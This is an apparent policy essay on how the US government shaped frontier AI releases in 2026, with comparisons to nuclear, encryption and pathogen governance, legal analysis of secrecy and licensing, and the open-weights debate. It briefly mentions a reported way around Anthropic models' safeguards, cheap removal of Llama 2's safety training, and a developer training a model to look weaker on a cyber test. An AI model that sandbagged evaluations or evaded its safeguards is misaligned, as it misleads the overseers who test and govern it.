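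A company that pauses a model's release can still use the model internally. According to Mills, unreleased models caused some of the industry's most shocking safety incidents, including the one at Hugging Face. They are also valuable targets for thieves, and they can produce dangerous knowledge, such as the cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding. An Anthropic spokesperson accepted the objection, telling Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training.

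If companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders will also find it harder to check what those models can do. The Cornell and Middlebury researchers could study GPT-2 because OpenAI gave them the model before releasing it, and open-source maintainers could judge Mythos Preview by the bugs it found in their code. Anthropic has begun to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Amodei wants the law to require every leading developer to have such evaluators, but for now Anthropic is doing so voluntarily.

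## Deployed systems: the US government's control over AI releases in 2026

Until June 2026, American AI companies decided who could use their newest models. Anthropic chose its partners for Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose the members of Daybreak. That summer US officials began to influence these choices, more often by asking than by using the law. Official documents and company statements confirm the main events, but many details come only from reporters' anonymous sources.

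### The June order and the testing center

By early May the White House was considering a formal role in vetting all new AI models, according to a New York Times report summarized in Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not to block them. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft from that month gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other partners, while some in the industry wanted 14 days.

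President Trump settled on 30 days in Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2. The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for the following:

- A classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the NSA decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- A voluntary framework under which developers can ask whether a model is covered and give the government up to 30 days' access to it.
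- Joint selection, by the developer and the government, of "trusted partners" who get the model early.
- A clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, although news reports usually describe them as a wait before public release. A company that followed both steps could therefore wait well over a month to sell its model.

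The order does not mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that was already testing new models. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that in May 2026 it had just expanded its work with AI companies. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its reports. The Journal's unnamed sources expected CAISI to keep testing models privately, and said some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays the story). CAISI did not stop publishing entirely, since its assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released that month,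 is public.

### A ban on two models and a request about a third

On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. The letter required Anthropic to get a license before sharing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 with any foreigner, in any country, as Cyber Security News reports in *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone. According to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Lutnick told Dario Amodei that the shutdown was the goal.

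The dispute began when Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, told the government about a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found only risks that other public models shared (O'Brien 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the NSA had found Anthropic's first repairs inadequate and made it do more. Outsiders can't tell who was right without the test results.

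Anthropic's models were still offline when Sam Altman told OpenAI employees on June 24 that the government wanted GPT-5.6 to go first to a short list of trusted partners, and would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said the request came from two White House offices, one that handles cybersecurity and one that handles science policy, and another source who said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. Axios believed this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

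OpenAI confirmed the request on June 26 and complied by limiting the release to about 20 customers, whom it did not name, although it thought the model was below its own danger threshold. It called this the best route to a wider release but objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", partly because it thought the process kept good tools from cyber defenders. CAISI carried out the evaluation, according to earlier reporting cited by Quartz (2026), and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions.

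| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the restriction | Export license requirement | Request |
| Best evidence for it | Commerce Department letters | OpenAI's statement |
| Began | June 12, after release | June 26, at launch |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody at first; selected defenders got Mythos 5 from June 26 | About 20 customers |
| Wider access | July 1 | July 9 |
| Length | 19 days | 13 days |

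OpenAI's public statement was milder than Altman's message to employees. In it, the company said only that it had told the government about its partners' participation, which could mean that OpenAI made the choice and officials only knew about it.

### July: who chooses the customers?

In mid-July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organizations could use the newest models. The story relied on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that the government would have to explicitly approve each partner in future releases to selected partners. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". ChinaTechNews reproduced the story in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

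The denial does not fit the June ban, which took two models off the market. It fits the GPT-5.6 preview better, since OpenAI could in principle have refused.

The same week, the administration launched the clearinghouse for software flaws under the name Gold Eagle. Its official job is to help with the backlog of unrepaired flaws. One of CNBC's sources said it would also put the White House in charge of deciding which companies get new models, though the June order gives the clearinghouse no such role.

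### August: a framework that outsiders can't read

The White House said it had completed the voluntary framework by the August 1 deadline. It reviewed the text with companies on August 4 but did not publish it. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among those present. The June order classified the cyber test but not the framework. Asked about this, an official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it to everyone (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

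What outsiders know of the contents comes from anonymous people briefed on the meetings, in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition.
- It excludes open-weight models.
- During the government's review, few employees may use the model. It has to stay in a high-security environment that logs everyone who uses it.
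- Officials from several agencies take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

The government also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. Testing at that stage is more realistic, but the developer has already paid for training and planned a launch, so a bad result is harder to act on.

The NSA has the most clearly defined role, because its director decides which models are covered. In late August its deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

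### September to December: the fight over the records

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom-of-information law on August 7 and sued on September 1. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes the group's complaint that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products and which customers could have them, without oversight by Congress or the public. In September the two sides agreed on a narrower request, but the government still refused to release the main documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

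Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that on October 30 the White House refused to release any part of the 30 records it listed in an index. One of them is the seven-page framework itself. An official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified, but the government now argued that disclosure could gravely damage national security.

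Another 28 records are messages to AI companies, almost all emails, naming trusted partners "cleared" for early access to a covered model. The government said it withheld them because the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

These few lines are the best evidence of how the system works. They suggest that a company sends in a list of customers and the government replies with the ones it has cleared. This is close to what Altman and CNBC's sources described. The messages run from June 25, the day before the GPT-5.6 preview, to September 17, so officials were clearing customers before the framework existed and continued for more than two months after the preview ended. The White House can still say that it does not approve releases if it counts only the decision to launch a model, not the choice of who gets it first.

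In November the Associated Press reported, again citing unnamed sources, that officials at the testing center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The center had by then been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) notes the concern that reporting to the White House would make the center less independent.

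In its December article about the NSA's cryptography request, Axios also claimed, citing anonymous sources, that the agency sometimes delays the release of models. If this is true, officials were by then affecting when models came out as well as who got them first, which the White House had denied in July.

### The law behind the requests and why companies comply

The June order gives officials no power to license AI models, and states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a compulsory system. The June 12 letter did have legal force. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Anthropic negotiated, and Commerce withdrew the requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The dispute therefore ended without a court ruling on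 whether the government can use export powers this way.

The legal authority for the access lists is less clear. When Protect Democracy asked for records of the legal basis, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld. Allen says the process has no legal authority "of any kind". Allen may be right about the framework, but overlooks the export powers that officials had just used.

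Those powers are probably one reason companies comply with mere requests. OpenAI received its request less than two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's best models off the market. Companies also want government business. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) describes them pitching ideas to keep getting federal contracts, and Trump had already ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to go public, which made a sudden ban especially unwelcome.

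Some other governments have more formal powers. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model, and China requires companies to pass a security assessment before they offer most chatbots to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. In the best-known European ban, Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over its handling of personal data, not over dangerous abilities.

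### Arguments for and against official control

The NSA studies foreign hackers, so it can use intelligence it could not share with a company to judge whether a model would add to what they can already do. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, and in the case of EternalBlue it kept a serious flaw to itself for years. Under the June order, the government can have a new model for up to 30 days before defenders outside government get it. The order requires limits on how officials may use the model during that time, but those limits are supposed to be in the framework, which the public can't read.

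Officials can also act faster than Congress. Anthropic's two models were back within three weeks, after the company strengthened their safeguards. But the ban took Mythos 5 away from cyber defenders for two weeks, and if Stamos is right, the problem that prompted it was not unique to Anthropic.

A third argument is that companies should not choose the partners, because they have customers and investors to please, some of whom were among the first Glasswing partners. But officials have favorites too, and this administration was in open conflict with one of the companies it was reviewing. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat working on a bipartisan AI bill, described the GPT-5.6 arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight." There is no public evidence that officials cleared partners for political reasons, but outsiders cannot check while the lists are secret.

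Secrecy about the tests is easier to defend, because publishing a cyber test would show adversaries what the NSA worries about and could let a developer train a model to look weaker on it. Neither concern applies to publishing who decides, how long a decision may take and how a company can object. The order creates no right that companies could enforce in court, and the leaked accounts of the framework do not mention an appeal. A company can refuse to take part, but after June it has reason to worry about the consequences.

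Anthropic, which lost the most in June, still said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set by law that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)).

Smaller companies complain instead that they have not seen the rules their largest competitors have read. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the framework published, and that open-source developers were mostly left out of the preview. Companies that were not briefed may not volunteer for a review they know little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The disadvantage is smaller for companies whose models are too weak to be covered, but they may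 still need to know the threshold before they build a stronger model.

The framework's classified test also measures only cyber abilities, although coding and biology were reportedly among the reasons for the scrutiny of GPT-5.6. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* notes that, judging by the leaks, the framework omits many of the main concerns about AI safety. A review just before release also comes too late for dangers that arise while a company is using a model internally.

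Some of Trump's allies think the reviews help China. On July 17, when the Chinese company Moonshot released a model that nearly matched Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." The delays so far have been short compared with the American lead. If the lead is four to seven months, as Britain's AI Security Institute estimated for cyber tasks, the 13-day GPT-5.6 preview took at most about a tenth of it. A full 30-day review would take up to a quarter, not counting any time with trusted partners.

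The reviews also do nothing about the models that worried Sacks. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 about four weeks after the White House finished its framework, which does not cover open-weight models from any country.

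## Comparative studies: how far the precedents carry over to AI

Scholars of AI policy who worry about catastrophe turn most often to nuclear technology as a precedent. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. Critics say the two technologies are too different. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even where they differ, because it makes bold proposals easier to discuss and provides both concepts, such as deterrence, and warnings against repeating mistakes.

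The answer works better for concepts and bold proposals than for warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work everywhere under an international body. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it thought the plan would lock in the American lead. The refusal is a warning about AI treaties only if today's rivals would distrust a similar offer for similar reasons. We also can't tell from the 43 works how many scholars find the analogy useful, because Hatz included only works that studied a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI.

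Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, the first report in a RAND series called "What Is AI Like?", compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer thinks the right model depends on how AI develops:

- If AI is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear-style international control may suit it.
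- If it poses little danger, private bodies could set its standards, as they do for the internet.
- If it is dangerous but cheap, shared norms among researchers, as in genetic engineering, may work better than aggressive controls like those on encryption.

A single AI model can fit two of these descriptions at different times. It is expensive to train, but once someone publishes its weights, others can use and modify it for far less.

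### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on six properties that affect whether restraint can last. AI is most like nuclear weapons before its release and most like encryption afterwards.

| | Nuclear weapons | Encryption | Pathogen research | Software flaws | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a scarce physical input | Yes | No | Partly | No | For training |
| Costs nothing to copy | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
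| Owner can withdraw access | Partly | No | No | No | Only while hosting it |
| Time for others to catch up | Years | Years | Months | Days to years | Months |
| A fix exists | No | Partly | Sometimes | Usually | Depends on the misuse |
| Civilian benefits | Large, separable | Very large | Disputed | Only from repair | Very large |

#### Scarce inputs

A nuclear bomb needs uranium or plutonium, although Kemp's work on centrifuges suggests that this barrier has weakened. Encryption and software exploits need only an ordinary computer. Pathogen research falls in between. It requires a laboratory and biological material, but some DNA suppliers do not screen their customers.

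Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialized chips. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that AI differs from nuclear weapons more than it resembles them, but they accept that this need for specialized hardware is a similarity. They estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power for building AI models.

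The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people, has drafted a treaty that relies on controlling chips. The draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the 10^24 limit. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

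Chips are harder to control than uranium in some ways. Hatz cites Sastry and colleagues, who point out that inspectors can't detect chips by radioactivity and that releasing trained weights has no close nuclear parallel. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. Scher and colleagues therefore also propose limits on some AI research, so their controls on chips depend partly on controlling ideas.

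#### Copies and withdrawal

Toby Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) cites estimates that spying sped up the Soviet project by one or two years. Even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and plants to produce fuel for each bomb. A thief who copies an AI model's weights has the finished product and needs only the computers to run it.

Encryption software and exploits also cost nothing to copy. A pathogen's genetic sequence is just as easy to copy, but using it takes laboratory skill. Nobody can recall a program, an exploit or a scientific paper once it has spread. A country that supplies reactor fuel can stop deliveries, although it can't take back what its customers have learned.

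A company that hosts its own model can withdraw it from everyone, as Anthropic did in June 2026. This control is incomplete because a rival can train its own model on the hosted model's answers, a method called distillation, and reproduce some of that model's abilities without stealing the weights.

#### How close the rivals are

Ord's dates show that the atomic bomb spread slowly, even with espionage. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States, Britain after seven, France after 15 and China after 19. China then took only three years to develop a hydrogen bomb, while France took eight, so the order in which countries acquire one technology is a poor guide to how fast they will develop the next.

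British intelligence kept the idea of public-key cryptography to itself for about six years. In biology, two groups submitted similar bird flu results in the same year. The time it takes outsiders to find a software flaw varies most and can range from days to years. In AI, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks in mid-2026. Scher and colleagues similarly guessed in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

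The essay *Reflections on making the atomic bomb* argues that pausing could make things worse by letting several parties reach the same ability at about the same time. It suggests that without the Manhattan Project, the bomb would have arrived several years later and in several countries at once.

Ord's history gives a reason to doubt this. Governments hesitated to pay for a bomb because they did not know whether one was feasible, and the Soviet Union expanded its project after Hiroshima proved that it was. If the United States had been slower, some of the countries that followed it would probably have been slower too. This argument is weaker for AI, because companies already believe that stronger models are possible and are spending heavily to build them.

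#### Fixes

Software makers can usually patch a flaw, even if the patch comes late. Nothing comparable protects a city from a nuclear weapon. Medical countermeasures exist for some pathogens and toxins, including the botulinum toxin whose sequence researchers withheld. Encryption is unusual because governments feared losing intelligence, and they partly made up for that loss by finding other ways to read messages.

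How far the precedents apply to AI depends on what people use it for. Programmers can fix the software flaws a model finds, but they can't stop people from trusting a cloned voice that sounds familiar. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against. If they are right, a head start for defenders may help much less in biology than it did in Project Glasswing.

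#### Civilian benefits

A country can get the large benefits of nuclear power without enriching uranium or extracting plutonium itself. Klyman and Piliero see no similar line between the benefits and dangers of AI, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help someone design poisons.

This claim is too strong for some subjects. Developers can filter knowledge of dangerous pathogens out of training data, and Anthropic's public model Fable 5 passes many risky questions to a weaker model. Harmful knowledge is harder to separate from useful knowledge in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers look for the same flaws.

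Export controls on encryption threatened a large civilian market. Vermeer recounts that in 1996 a National Academies report concluded that the advantages of wider encryption use outweighed the disadvantages, and most of the controls were gone within a few years. Pathogen research has a weaker commercial lobby, and scientists still dispute how much the riskiest experiments help. A software flaw has no civilian use, so disclosing it helps only by letting people repair it or protect themselves.

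Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should focus less on limiting the spread of AI and more on how countries use it. They cite the 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking. Such promises can influence governments, which have reputations and can retaliate against each other, but do little to deter an anonymous criminal with a downloaded model.

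### Could the US government make AI research secret?

Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine two ways the government could stop dangerous AI from spreading. It could require a license to release a model, or classify AI research under a law like the Atomic Energy Act, making it a crime to publish certain findings. Classification would be much harder to defend in court.

The main obstacle is the rule against prior restraint. Unlike punishment after publication, a ban beforehand keeps the public from seeing the material and judging whether the censor was right, so American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers continue printing the Pentagon Papers even though they were classified. Mark and Scher take their test from that case, under which a ban is valid only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable"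 damage.

The judge in the *Progressive* case thought an article on the hydrogen bomb was dangerous enough to block, but no higher court reviewed the ruling. The government would find it harder to block AI research. In 2025 Mark and Scher knew of no destruction by AI that the government could use as evidence. The government could now show a judge models that write working exploits, but a paper on a better training method would lead to an attack only if someone used the method to train a model, at great expense, and someone then misused the model.

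Secrecy would also be difficult in practice. Ord reports that after the US government removed a sentence about a reactor problem from the Smyth Report, Soviet readers compared the two versions and noticed what was missing. Officials who withdrew an AI paper already online would risk drawing the same kind of attention.

#### Licensing a release

Courts are more tolerant of licensing if the law sets clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. The White House's 2026 framework is voluntary. If it became compulsory in its present form, its secret standards and the lack of any known way to appeal would be obvious weaknesses.

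These safeguards matter only if releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but not a model's weights, which are machine instructions that nobody reads. They rely partly on the appeals decision in the *Bernstein* encryption case, but the court withdrew that decision, so the question is still open. They also think courts would protect the text people produce with a model as their own speech. Rules about what a model may write could therefore be harder to defend than rules about who may download it.

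Courts sometimes allow restrictions on speech for national security. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training terrorist groups, even in peaceful activities, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on open models. The comparison is imperfect because the trainers knew which groups they would be helping, while a developer who publishes a model makes it available to everyone.

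Mark and Scher also argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts now expect clear authority for rules of such economic and political importance. No court has ruled on whether the export powers that officials used against Anthropic are enough. Senators made a similar argument for legislation in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), which asked the administration to work with Congress on a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework".

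A regulator might also be too slow. By Mark and Scher's figures, two White House reviews and a public comment period could take about eight months, longer than closed models' recent lead over open ones. They want Congress to waive some of these steps, which would save time but also remove a chance for outsiders to find mistakes.

#### Secrets that a model may already contain

Zhang and Henderson propose a reading under which the weights of an open model that contains nuclear weapons information might already be Restricted Data. If a company hosts the model and can block answers that reveal this information, perhaps only those answers would be Restricted Data.

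The Act lets the government seek a court order against someone who is about to violate it, so the government could try to stop a release in advance. To convict a developer, it would have to show at least that the developer had reason to believe the information would be used to harm the United States. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a company's own warnings about nuclear risks could count as evidence of this. Using the warnings this way would discourage companies from publishing their safety findings.

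Courts have not settled whether the Act covers private citizens' own work. Zhang and Henderson ask whether restricting information is the right tool if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets. They suggest paying more attention to later steps, which for a bomb would include getting the fuel.

### The case for publishing model weights

In July 2026 PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter* reported that US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 signatories by August 3, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after publishing them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they think openness may be one of the most important ways to make AI safe.

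The case for releasing open-weight models is stronger when we consider marginal risk. Attackers can already download GLM-5.3, so an American open-weight model of the same ability would add little danger, and it would give defenders another supplier.

Openness also allows better scrutiny. Anyone with the weights can run tests that the developer did not think of or would not have allowed, and may find failures that outsiders could not detect in a closed model. For example, because Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, researchers could show how cheaply people can undo its safety training.

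A third argument is that many defenders working separately will find problems that a few approved partners miss. Attackers already use advanced AI, so the signatories want defenders to have comparably strong models. Hugging Face, for example, had to use a Chinese model to investigate its breach.

The last argument, about power, comes from Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), he warns that an institution that controls access to frontier AI may begin to see itself as the technology's governor, and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system."

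The shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026 and the government's secret access lists support this concern. Neither could have affected people running a downloaded model on their own computers. If a few companies and agencies hold the strongest systems, everyone else also depends on their security and honesty.

Many signatories have a commercial interest in openness. Chip makers and cloud companies earn money when customers run their own models. The letter also defends distillation, which Willison (2026) found surprising. Google and OpenAI signed but keep their strongest models closed, so signing does not mean they think every model should be open.

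### The reply from supporters of structured access

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. Dario Amodei replied on July 27 that the company had never asked for one. In his statement, which Anthropic published, he called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He admitted that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies from competition, but said it would do little to stop criminals (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

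According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all capable models, open or closed. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about models that fail such tests. He also rejects the claim that open weights necessarily make AI safer or help defenders more than attackers.

Supporters of structured access can accept that a second equally capable open model adds little risk and still object to releasing the first, which may add a great deal and which nobody can take back. Small increases in risk can also add up.

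AI companies can allow outside scrutiny without publishing a model's weights by letting outside researchers work inside the company or study the model under supervision. This works only if the researchers are independent, because a company that chooses its own examiners can exclude the ones most likely to embarrass it.

Their answer to the argument about many defenders is strongest in biology, where having more people look for a danger may not produce a remedy. Their answer on power is weaker because it would take public rules, independent judges and a right of appeal to limit how the companies and agencies use their control, and the United States had none of these for AI releases in 2026.

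Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests a middle course, in which experts assess the risk of releasing an open-weight model at a given level of ability and decide whether release is safe under current conditions. As defenses improve, a model too dangerous to publish one year might be acceptable the next.

### Evidence that would separate the two sides

Better measurements could settle part of this dispute:

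- **Marginal risk.** An uplift study could compare how much a proposed open model helps people with how much the best available one does. A large difference in results would favor holding the model back.
- **Attack and defense.** GLM-5.3's release offers a natural test. If attackers began to exploit many more of the flaws it can find, and defenders did not repair them faster, the case for openness in cybersecurity would weaken. Researchers would have to separate the model's effect from that of other models and shorter disclosure deadlines.
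- **Scrutiny.** Two teams could examine the same model, one with the weights and the other through supervised access. If they found the same serious problems, publishing the weights would be less necessary for safety research.
- **Safeguards.** Skilled attackers could try to restore dangerous knowledge that a developer had filtered out of a large open-weight model. If they failed even with good data and the ability to search the internet, developers could publish more models safely.

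The argument about power is harder to settle by experiment. People can agree on how much a release would help attackers and still disagree about how much danger to accept in order to keep a few companies or officials from controlling the technology.
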